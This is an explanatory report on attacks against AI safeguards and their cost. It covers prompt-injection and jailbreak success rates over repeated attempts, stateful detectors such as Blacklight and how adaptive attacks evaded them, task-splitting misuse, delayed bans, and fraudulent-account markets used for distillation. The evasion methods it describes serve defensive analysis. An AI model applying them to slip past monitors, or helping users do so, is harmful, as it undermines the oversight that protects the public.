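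Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, in which the model operates a graphical screen, and each of 40 coding scenarios. The browser test allowed ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. A separate benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, measures the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts.

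The last column of the table is 1 − (1 − b)^n, where b is the per-attempt rate. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, and all the models used extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before acting.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Scenarios where an attack succeeded | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10% | 45% |
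| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 200 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7% | 66% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 33% | 67% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 63% | 98% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 10 | 7% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 15-attempt benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 20% | 38% |

Every figure is lower than independence predicts, and most are much lower. The attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test show why. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5% per attempt, and none of the 200 attempts in each of the other 13 succeeded, so the 0.54% average doesn't describe either group. Only Sonnet 5 in the browser test comes close to the prediction, partly because a low success rate and ten attempts leave little room for a difference.

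So attempts do not behave as independent draws with a single b. Some targets fall quickly, while others withstand everything this attacker tries. An attacker with one fixed goal may gain nothing by retrying, but one who can choose among many goals will settle on a weak one. The figures also can't rule out that a better attacker would break the scenarios that held. For instance, Shade was trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5 in the coding test.

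Attack success still rises with repeated attempts, which can remove most of a detector's benefit. In the coding test in the February 2026 card, Anthropic found that safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18.3% to 1.6%, about elevenfold, but cut the rate after 200 attempts from 70% to 25%, less than threefold. Safeguards helped the same model less on computer use. In the Opus 4.5 card, they lowered its single-attempt success rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts was 85.7% without them and 92.9% with them. That difference is one scenario and probably due to chance, but there is no sign of lasting protection.

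An older set of figures is less reliable because Anthropic later said that it and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors in the benchmark behind them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in this benchmark, another from Gray Swan, succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within 100, so the gap between the reported and predicted rates again grows with the number of tries. The corrected figure for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts, for injections hidden in outside content, was 16.5%. The two results may not cover the same mix of attacks, and the old percentages are not a sound measure of risk.

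### Predicting the next thousand attempts

Researchers who study jailbreaks usually handle the problem by giving each harmful request its own success rate. *The Great Pretender* (2026), for example, assumes that attempts are independent only once a request's rate is fixed. It focuses mainly on whether an attack works every time, so it averages p^k over requests, where p is a request's success rate and k the number of attempts. The same average applies to Greenblatt's attacker, who has to escape the monitors on all 100 queries. With p = 1 for half the attackers and p = 0.9 for the rest, the average is about 50%, as before.

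*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the idea to predict the success rate over many attempts from the results of a few. It assumes that the success rates of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the Beta function. Testers estimate α and β from a few attempts per request, then use the formula with a larger N. With α = 0.1 and β = 4.9, the average success rate is 2%, but most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed often. The formula gives a 27% chance of success within 100 attempts, compared with 87% if every request had the same 2% rate.

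Such predictions become less certain as they extend to more attempts. Under the Beta assumption, the share of requests that have resisted all N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to N^−α, a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success does not follow a clean power law in N. It also suggests that the apparent speeding-up at large N reported in earlier work could come from limited dataset size. A company that has tested 200 attempts per request should therefore be careful about what it claims for 10,000.

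The attempts also have to differ. If nothing in the model or the defence is random, sending the same prompt 100 times gives the same result each time and counts as one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for repeats by counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means that nearly every attempt produced a different response, but the attempts may still not be independent.

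These measurements all concern b. The tests let the attacker fail hundreds of times without losing access, and Anthropic calls its own set-up deliberately permissive, partly because repeated attempts on a real system would raise the chance of detection. Greenblatt's 99.4% depends on c, and on whether c is the same for every attacker. To measure c and how it varies, testers would have to send long series of queries to a monitored system that bans anyone it catches, and record which testers are never caught.

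## Can failed attempts give the attacker away?

Attackers who can't see inside a system have to learn about it by sending it inputs and watching the responses, and the operator can record every input. An attacker's long series of inputs may look quite unlike an ordinary user's, even if no single input looks suspicious. So an operator who keeps good records may catch attackers even with a weak detector.

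### Why attackers have to probe

An attacker with white-box access to an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the output without querying the deployed system. With only black-box access, the attacker has to estimate this by changing a picture slightly, noting whether the label changes, and repeating. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tested two standard attacks of this kind on small photographs. The attacks needed an average of about 14,700 and 325,200 queries per photograph. Most of these queries were near-copies, because the attacker was searching close to one picture for the boundary between two labels.

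Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that research on attacks tends to skip this stage, which security specialists call reconnaissance. Their main example is a 2023 attack on software that looks for hospital staff opening patients' records without good reason. The attack's designers assumed that a nurse or doctor could obtain the internals of the detection model. Even in a version where the attacker knew only part of the access log, that part contained about 24,700 of a week's accesses. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor working all seven days would see about 140 patients, and they think that asking for the model would itself look suspicious.

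Some attackers leave no trail. Those who practise on their own copy of a classifier may send the real one only the finished picture. An attacker who would accept any mistake doesn't need to search either. Chen and colleagues' classifier was 92% accurate, so an attacker would need about 13 ordinary photographs, on average, to find one that it got wrong.

### Store, compare, set a threshold, act

Chen and colleagues proposed stateful detection as a way of catching the search itself. Their system works in four steps.

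1. It stores each user's recent queries, for a fixed time or up to a fixed number. It keeps a list of 256 numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself, which saves space and reduces the risk to users' privacy.
2. It compares each new query with the stored ones. A neural network called a similarity encoder produces the 256 numbers, and its training makes a photograph and a slightly rotated or brightened copy come out nearly the same. The system finds the 50 stored queries closest to the new one and averages their distances.
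3. It flags the query if the average falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which the system would flag 0.1% of the ordinary pictures in the classifier's training set if a user sent them in random order.
4. It acts. The system clears that user's store, and the operator bans the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries.

The system can't flag anyone before their 51st query, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. Using more neighbours allows a looser threshold at the same false positive rate, but the benefit levels off at around 50.

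The system raised 288 detections per successfully altered picture against one standard attack and 6,377 against the other. That is about one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate the design allows. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, they lose at least 288 accounts for each successfully altered picture.

Chen and colleagues then tried to beat their own system by disguising each query to look unlike the others. Many disguises backfired. Adding random noise, for example, spoiled what the attacker could learn from the answers, so the attack almost never succeeded, and the system still detected the queries about as fast as its design allows. The best disguise came from a neural network trained for the purpose, which let the attack succeed 76% of the time. Each success triggered 97 detections on average, but only 12 when the system compared raw pixels instead of using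 the encoder.

### Where the $1,500 comes from

They also estimated the cost of avoiding detection entirely with a single account. Suppose the system remembers each user's last 10,000 queries, and the attacker somehow knows exactly when the next query would trigger a detection. Before sending that query, the attacker can send 10,000 unrelated pictures to push the earlier queries out of the system's memory. The best attack would otherwise trigger 97 detections, so the attacker needs about 97 × 10,000 = 970,000 queries. At the $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Google then charged for its image service, the attack would cost about $1,500. Without the defence, it would cost about $20.

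If the system instead kept every query for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait 97 times, which adds up to more than a year.

The estimate understates the attacker's costs in one respect, because a real attacker wouldn't know when the next detection was due. In other respects it makes the defence look stronger than it is. It assumes that the attacker wants to keep one account. An attacker willing to lose 97 accounts pays $20 in query fees plus the price of the accounts, which is cheaper if each account costs less than about $15. The $1,500 also scales with the size of the store, which Chen and colleagues chose, and the figure of 97 comes from the best attack they could find in 2019.

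In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested newer attacks on the same defence and needed fewer accounts, between 2 and 21 per picture. The lowest figures came from attacks that would accept any wrong label. Two attacks, like Chen and colleagues', aimed for a chosen wrong label and saw only the classifier's answer. They needed 19 and 21 accounts, although the two teams measured the size of the change to the picture differently. With about 20 detections instead of 97, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a cost of roughly $300 for staying undetected on one account.

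### What a rejection reveals

If a defence stores each account's queries separately, an attacker can evade it by spreading queries over several accounts. Blacklight, a defence published in 2022, therefore keeps one store for all users. As Feng and colleagues describe it, Blacklight rounds a picture's pixel values to coarse steps, turns many short segments of the picture into codes called hashes, and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. If a new picture shares enough hashes with any stored fingerprint, Blacklight refuses to classify it. It doesn't ban anyone, because its inventors assumed attackers could easily open new accounts.

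Blacklight's inventors reported that none of the standard attacks succeeded. They estimated that an attacker who waited for the store to reset each day would need about three years to succeed. Feng and colleagues ran six standard attacks against Blacklight on three collections of images, and none of those succeeded either.

Feng and colleagues then adapted the attacks to use the defences' responses. When a query is refused, the attacker learns that the picture was too close to an earlier one, and when it is answered, that it wasn't. The adapted attacks used this to work out how different the queries had to be, and kept them just different enough. Feng and colleagues tested Blacklight and two other defences that reject similar queries. For each defence, on every collection of images they tried it on, at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. One attack on small photographs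 needed about 900 queries with no defence and 1,540 against Blacklight, which added less than a dollar to its cost. Across the attacks, they estimated the extra cost at $1 to $18 per picture.

When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter about similarity, it wrongly refused 0.9% of harmless pictures instead of 0.2%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight was combined with PIHA, another defence, one attack succeeded 95% of the time.

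The $1,500 and $18 estimates differ partly because the two teams priced different kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues priced one that never triggers a detection, while Feng and colleagues priced one that triggers some on purpose, against a system whose only response is to refuse the query. An operator who also counted refusals and reviewed the accounts or addresses behind them would add a cost that the $1 to $18 estimate leaves out.

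### Similar queries from honest users

A stateful detector can also mistake an honest user for an attacker, since many people have good reasons to send similar pictures. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that reducing these mistakes lowers the best detection rate a defence can achieve.

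Their simplest model has a detector that flags a query only if its fingerprint exactly matches an earlier one. Let f be the false positive rate, and q the chance that the attacker's random change gives a typical picture a new fingerprint. The detection rate can't exceed 1 − q(1 − f). If q is 0.6, cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 0.1% lowers this ceiling from 46% to about 40%. If the attacker makes larger changes and q rises to 0.9, the ceiling at a 0.1% false positive rate drops to about 10%. But larger changes also make the attacker's measurements less accurate, as Chen and colleagues found when they made their disguises stronger.

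Hooda and colleagues proved a similar result for detectors that compare distances with a threshold. Both proofs concern the ceiling, which moves little when the false positive rate is already as low as an operator would want. Their measurements are more informative. When they ran the comparison methods of Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million pictures, every gain in detection came with more false positives, and this tradeoff worsened as the attacker's changes grew.

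To escape the trade-off, a detector needs some evidence besides similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the classifier's confidence. Frames from a fixed security camera resemble one another about as closely as an attacker's queries do. But an attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the classifier's confidence in the original label tends to drift during the attack, while for camera frames it only fluctuates. The system first groups similar queries, using secret random choices that make the comparison harder to predict. Once a group has at least 15 queries, a statistical test checks whether the confidence scores are drifting. The operator can run this test even if users never see the scores.

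Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among 7,000 harmless pictures, including 2,000 camera frames. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged 91% of the attack queries on larger photographs, but also 42% of the harmless pictures, mostly camera frames. After they tuned it to flag fewer harmless pictures, it flagged none of them, but only 54% of the attack queries. Their own system flagged nearly all the attack queries and, on average, 6% of the harmless pictures (9% at worst). On small photographs, their system flagged every attack query and no harmless pictures.

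A 6% false positive rate is still 60 times the rate that Chen and colleagues aimed for, though few services would receive so many camera frames. The evidence that the defence works against adaptive attackers is thinner. Lee and colleagues ran two of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks against the similarity check, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But neither attack beat Blacklight on small photographs in their tests, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so Lee and colleagues' versions of the attacks may have been weaker. They also report no test with an attack designed to get around the drift check. As with earlier defences, an outside team would need to confirm the result.

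### Counting the queries that get flagged

Most attack research counts every query as equally costly. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this makes no sense for a system whose job is to find forbidden content. Someone trying to post a pornographic picture on a social network loses almost nothing by uploading a harmless one, but each picture that the filter flags brings a suspension closer. They write the attacker's cost as

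cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flag.

The table gives Debenedetti and colleagues' counts for existing attacks on a classifier of large photographs. Each figure is the median number of queries needed to reduce the change in the picture to a set size. They treated the picture's true label as the forbidden one, so a query counted as flagged whenever the classifier still gave the right answer.

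| Attack | Limit on the change | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Whole picture | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | Whole picture | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Whole picture | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Whole picture | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Each pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Each pixel | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half the queries in every attack were flagged. The attacks' designers had greatly reduced the total number of queries over several years, but had never specifically tried to avoid flags.

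Debenedetti and colleagues then redesigned some of the attacks to send fewer flagged queries, though more harmless-looking ones, which cut the flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of nude and sexual images, the original RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the redesigned version needed 311, 79 of them flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues converted flags into accounts using a rule from Meta's published policy, under which a user loses posting rights for a day after seven violations. At seven flags per account, the original attack uses up 25 accounts and the new one 12. By their cost formula, the new version is cheaper once a flag costs about as much as an ordinary query. The trade is much less attractive for some other attacks. One redesign of HopSkipJump saved about 340 flags per picture but needed more than a million extra unflagged queries,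 so it lowers the total cost only if a flag costs over 3,000 times as much as a query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the real ratio on social networks is between 1,000 and 10,000.

Even 79 flags is a lot, because if the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pictures, an ordinary user sending 311 would expect no flags, or perhaps one. Eykholt and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack if it gives the defender time to react. They say attackers' reconnaissance is so conspicuous that simple detection techniques can stop existing attacks before they really begin, though they concede that these techniques may not suit every application.

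Drawing fewer flags mainly helps an attacker when the operator rarely follows them up. If each flag has an independent 1% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who draws 172 flags has an 82% chance of being banned, and one who draws 79 has a 55% chance. If the chance per flag is 5%, those probabilities rise to above 99.9% and about 98%.

The redesigned attacks draw fewer flags by sending more near-copies of the same picture, which may make them easier to catch with stateful detection, since it looks for near-copies. Debenedetti and colleagues say that their cost measure leaves such defences out. Feng and colleagues avoided similar queries but did not try to limit how many a content filter would flag. If a defender tracked both similarity and flags, an attacker would have to keep the queries unlike one another and keep most of them from being flagged. Neither team tested whether that is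 feasible.

### Questions that look innocent one at a time

Comparing queries for similarity works less well for chatbots. The Blacklight paper claims perfect detection of an attack that swaps words for synonyms in film reviews, but a jailbreaker can rewrite an entire prompt. Many honest customers also send almost the same prompt thousands of times a day, for instance to summarise invoices. The number of flagged queries and the combined content of a user's questions give a chatbot's operator better evidence.

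Counting flags is useful while an attacker is still developing a jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in 2026 that an automated attack got past two deployed classifiers but triggered many flags in the process. It recommended that companies monitor their traffic as a whole as well as each conversation.

Some misuse draws no flags because the user splits a forbidden project into small questions that each look innocent, then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) set out to measure this problem and the stateful defences that might deal with it. Leading models consistently refuse the benchmark's questions, so an attacker has a reason to split them up. Weaker open-weight models can't answer them, so the attacker can't just use one of those instead of the guarded system. In the tests, splitting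 up a task was an effective way to misuse a model, and the results pointed to stateful defences as a countermeasure.

A defence of this kind has to judge the purpose of a set of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project requires five particular facts and that one ordinary user in a hundred asks about each of them. If those interests were unrelated, only one user in ten billion would ask about all five, and the combination would be very strong evidence against the user. But interests are related, and a chemistry student may well ask about all five in an afternoon, so the combination is much weaker evidence than the multiplication suggests. The most useful combinations for detection would be ones that no ordinary course or job would lead someone to ask about.

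The operator also has to keep the history long enough to see how the questions combine, and an attacker can spread them over months or several accounts. Image researchers could store only 256 numbers per picture, but a company that wants to know what a user is trying to do probably has to keep much more of the conversation, which intrudes more on users' privacy.

### Blocking at once or flagging quietly

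Blocking prevents the harm a particular answer would do, but it also tells the attacker that the attempt failed. Feng and colleagues' attacks relied on this information. Chen and colleagues worried that even a ban could reveal something about their secret similarity encoder, since the attacker sees which query came just before it. They calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each banned account, roughly as much as finding out which of 50 equally likely answers is correct. They thought an attacker would need thousands of accounts at that rate to learn enough to fool the encoder.

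An operator can reduce the leak by delaying bans. If the system bans a user only when their number of queries next reaches a power of two, each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits. The delay gives the attacker some extra queries, and might halve the number of accounts they need for a direct attack. But it does fairly little harm in this setting, because only the finished picture is harmful and the attacker may be thousands of queries away from it.

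With a chatbot, the answers themselves can be the harm. In Greenblatt's bioterrorism example, where each query has a 5% chance of detection and the project needs 100 answers, about 0.6% of attackers finish. If the company quietly lets another 20 queries through after each detection, only detections in the first 80 queries come in time, and the share who finish rises to about 1.7%. A company might accept that if the delay stopped attackers from learning how the monitors work and lowering the detection rate. Even with no delay, a fall from 5% to 4% would also let 1.7% finish, and a larger fall would let more finish. But if ten answers were enough to do the damage, a delay of 20 queries would prevent the company from ever stopping an attacker in time.

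A company can also block the most dangerous answers immediately but delay banning the account, so that the attacker learns that one attempt failed but not that a reviewer is reading the rest. Two-stage classifiers like the one Anthropic described in 2026 already hide some information, because the user sees only the result of the second check. Each visible block still gives the attacker some information, so delaying the ban works best when few attempts come close to the blocking threshold.

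Operators could also hide the block by sending back a false answer, but Feng and colleagues found two problems with doing this for image classifiers. Attackers could probably spot random answers by repeating queries and looking at the pattern, and a random wrong label could give them the misclassification they wanted without any change to the picture. A chatbot that gave false answers to suspicious questions would also mislead honest users flagged by mistake, who would have no refusal to appeal.

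## What does a banned account cost the attacker?

The value of catching and banning an attacker depends on how hard it is for them to get a new account, which the detector does not affect. An attacker who can buy one for a few cents will barely notice a ban, while one who had to show a passport may be unable to return.

### The cost of a first bypass

Let A be the price of an account, including whatever the attacker spends to get it past the operator's sign-up checks, and let q be the price of a query. The attacker opens a new account after every ban and keeps trying until one attempt gets through. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/b attempts on average, which costs q/b. As in the earlier example, the attacker loses c/b accounts on the way, and needs one more for the attempt that works. That gives

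expected cost of a first bypass = A(1 + c/b) + q/b.

With illustrative values of b = 2%, c = 10% and q = $0.05, the attacker needs an average of 50 attempts, which cost $2.50, and six accounts. At $2 an account, the total is $14.50. If each account needs a verified identity that costs $200, the total rises to about $1,200 with the same detector.

The formula assumes that operators treat new and old accounts the same, but they don't have to. Twitter used to disable new accounts on weaker evidence than established ones, so sellers advertised accounts that were already months old.

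### What accounts sell for

To find out what fraudulent accounts cost, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission, for *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013). The median price was four cents an account, and sellers filled 70% of orders within a day. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, 92% of sign-up attempts failed. The sellers retried from thousands of internet addresses until they had enough accounts.

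Confirming an email address raised the average price by 56%, but only from 3.0 to 4.7 cents. Confirming a phone number raised prices more. The same sellers advertised Facebook accounts at about $0.10 without a phone check and $0.45 to $1.50 with one, which suggests a factor of about 5 to 15. Thomas and colleagues also report that phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times as much as Twitter accounts without phone checks, but that figure compares different services.

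They then helped Twitter disable 95% of the several million accounts they had traced to these sellers. Prices hardly moved afterwards, but 90% of the accounts they bought immediately after the purge were suspended on arrival. A buyer who has to order ten accounts to get one that works pays ten times the advertised price, unless the seller replaces the suspended ones, as some promised to do for 48 hours.

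Phone checks also get cheaper to pass when attackers find a new supply of numbers. In *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Iatskiv, Grier and McCoy (2014) tracked the market for phone-verified Google accounts for ten months. Sellers began using free internet phone numbers, and the price fell by 30–40% until Google penalised the carriers they used most. A presentation of the same work, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, gives prices of $85 to $500 per 1,000 accounts and recommends watching prices for early warning that a defence is failing. An AI company could do this by regularly buying accounts on its own service, which would give it a measured value for A.

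More recent prices come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what sellers charge to pass the text-message check on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the average price over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. When they tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large seller and over 90% with another.

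The table applies the formula to some of these prices and to hypothetical detectors, with q still at $0.05. An account on a paid AI service costs more than a text-message check, so the real figures for those services would be higher.

| Price of an account (A) | b = 2%, c = 10% | Catch rate doubled (c = 20%) | Bypass rate halved (b = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 (Twitter account, 2013) | $2.74 | $2.94 | $5.44 |
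| $0.26 (text-message check, US) | $4.06 | $5.36 | $7.86 |
| $2 (invented) | $14.50 | $24.50 | $27.00 |
| $4.93 (text-message check, Japan) | $32.08 | $56.73 | $59.23 |
| $200 (invented verified identity) | $1,202.50 | $2,202.50 | $2,205.00 |

With four-cent accounts, doubling the catch rate adds only 7% to the attacker's costs, because nearly all the money goes on queries. A company that invests in better monitoring is then mostly wasting its money, at least against attackers who are willing to keep buying accounts, and would do better to block more attempts. With $200 accounts, doubling the catch rate raises the attacker's costs by almost exactly as much as halving the bypass rate.

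### What the cost has to outweigh

Whether $14.50 is a lot depends on what the attacker gains. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) similarly argued that a CAPTCHA should be valued by how much it reduces the attacker's profit, even though anyone could buy their way past it. Companies paid workers in low-wage countries to solve CAPTCHAs by hand and sold the answers for as little as $1 per 1,000.

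Their example is email spam. They used an estimate that each message earned a spammer about $0.00001, so an email account that cost $0.001 in CAPTCHA fees paid for itself after about 100 messages. If the provider closes the account before then, the spammer loses money. They warn that the earnings figure comes from a single study. The same method applies to bans, which deter an attacker when the expected cost of getting through exceeds what the answer is worth to them.

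A cost of $14.50 is probably more than enough to deter someone who is curious or who wants a chatbot to write something rude. It would be trivial to a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars, and irrelevant to a group trying to build a biological weapon. Against a group like that, a ban has to do something besides cost money, such as lead to an arrest.

Stronger checks burden honest users more, so Motoyama and colleagues suggest holding them back until the attacker would break even. They report that Google asked for a text-message check only after a sign of trouble, such as several sign-ups from one internet address. Gmail accounts, which had sold for about $8 per 1,000, then became hard to find at any price. The evidence for this shortage was anecdotal, and within four years the sellers in the later Google study were delivering phone-verified accounts in a day or two.

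### Using a working attack more than once

The costs above are for one bypass. If a project needs 100 answers and each one requires a new search for a bypass, the expected total with the same invented numbers is about $1,250 with $2 accounts and about $100,000 with $200 identities.

A universal jailbreak changes this, because the attacker searches once and then reuses the result. Each further answer costs q + rA, where r is the chance that one use of the working jailbreak leads to a ban. If r is 1% and an identity costs $200, each further answer costs $2.05 and the whole project about $1,400, or $14 an answer instead of $1,000. If the monitors still catch 10% of the uses that get past the block, each further answer costs $20.05 and the project about $3,200. Quiet monitoring of unblocked answers therefore keeps some of its value after blocking has failed.

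If fifty people share a jailbreak that cost $1,200 to find, the search costs them $24 each. But each of them still needs an account, and has to replace it after a ban. Making accounts harder to replace therefore has an advantage over making jailbreaks harder to find, because one skilled person can do the search for everyone else but can't so easily pass a passport check for them.

The number of times an attacker can reuse a jailbreak depends partly on how quickly the operator fixes it. CAPTCHAs are an early example. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles. Human solvers cost 50 cents per 1,000, so the program would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper, and the puzzle's designers would probably have changed it by then. The owner of one solving service had tried such programs and called them "a big waste of time". In the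 jailbreak example, if the operator fixed the jailbreak after ten uses, the search alone would cost the attacker about $120 per use.

### Accounts by the thousand

The best public evidence about accounts on AI services comes from Anthropic's complaints about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. The letter describes 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks, or about 1,150 per account (Kundu, 2026, *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*).

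At those rates, the price of an account adds little to the cost of each exchange. A $2 account that lasts for 670 exchanges adds about 0.3 cents to each one, and even a $200 identity would add only 30 cents. Anthropic described still heavier use by September. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account.

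Anthropic made these attributions itself, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The figures show that an organised buyer can obtain accounts by the tens of thousands. They are little help in estimating how fast a company would catch someone asking about weapons, because most of the requests Anthropic describes concerned ordinary subjects such as coding and data analysis, and looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic's evidence was the pattern across accounts, which takes longer to appear than a single forbidden question.

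Such buyers often go through resellers instead of opening accounts themselves. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. A reseller can spread the price of an account over many customers, so the A that each one pays may be far below the price of opening an account alone. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) reports that open markets for fraudulent accounts have kept expanding since late 2024, though DomainTools is a security company and has a commercial interest in the problem.

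Attackers can also take over other people's accounts. *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts* (Montti, 2026) describes attackers who use stolen sessions, the records that keep a user logged in, to get into people's accounts and use up their allowance. The attacker has to spend money or effort only on the theft, and a ban falls on the victim. Any identity check the victim passed at sign-up helps the attacker, because the account looks genuine.

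In a CNBC interview reported in Romanian in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. He thinks it is very hard to stop this completely but worth the effort to slow it down.

### Raising the price of coming back

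The best-documented way to raise A is to make phone numbers harder to get. The Cambridge prices differ about sixtyfold between Russia and Japan, although the countries differ in many other ways. Governments have started to restrict the supply. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the racks of SIM cards that sellers use. By that September, a Russian ban on registering accounts for other people had led sellers to suspend Russian numbers, but they kept selling numbers from other countries.

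Restricting phone carriers can harm many honest users. When Google restricted the carriers that sellers relied on, it limited some Indian and Indonesian phone companies to one account per number. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues reported in their slides that between 91% and 99% of accounts at the most abused companies in those countries were legitimate. Even at the worst internet-phone carrier, 41% of the accounts were legitimate.

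Links between accounts let an operator turn one detection into many bans. Suppose the attacker buys accounts in batches of five, and the operator bans the whole batch whenever it detects one account. The attacker then uses up six batches instead of six accounts, which raises the cost of the bypass from $14.50 to $62.50. Anthropic says it connected DeepSeek's accounts partly through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Stolen cards make payment methods less useful for linking accounts, and Adevărul reports that stolen card details are sold on underground markets.

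The Twitter study suggests that links work better against careless sellers than careful ones. Twitter eventually suspended 57% of the unused accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought on Fiverr, a marketplace for small freelance jobs, where sellers often reused internet addresses. It suspended only 5% of those from dedicated web shops, which had many more addresses and kept their accounts separate. Honest people also share addresses and cards, for example in a family or small company, so an operator that bans on a link alone will sometimes punish them for what somebody else did.

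Identity documents should raise A much further, but there is less evidence about how far. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that AI companies refuse questions that could serve good or harmful ends unless the user has proved who they are. In its biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, laboratory protocols for gene editing require an identity check, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. This would also make it harder to split a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions, since the sensitive ones would need a credential however the attacker worded them.

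He estimates that an identity check costs the company less than $2 per user. The attacker pays for a false or borrowed identity that passes the check. The market studies above priced phone checks, not documents, so the $200 in the example is a guess. Wybitul's proposal is also untested, and a check at sign-up can't stop someone from hijacking the account later. One remedy is to check again. Only 47% of the Twitter accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought came with the login for the linked email address, so asking users to reconfirm that address would have locked many buyers out.

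Wybitul estimates that even crudely requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, but the burden on those users could be heavy. A company's records linking real names to sensitive questions could leak or be used for surveillance, and researchers in countries without the right certificates might lose access altogether. Wybitul suggests manual approval as a stopgap for these researchers but doesn't estimate how long they would wait.

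Attackers will also try to join programmes that give approved users more access. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for its security research programme and its educational and start-up accounts because attackers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. It does not say how many impostors the tighter checks have stopped or how many genuine applicants they have delayed. Greenblatt's plan for biology similarly relies on a passport check, and it assumes that a banned user can't easily return, which is an assumption about A.

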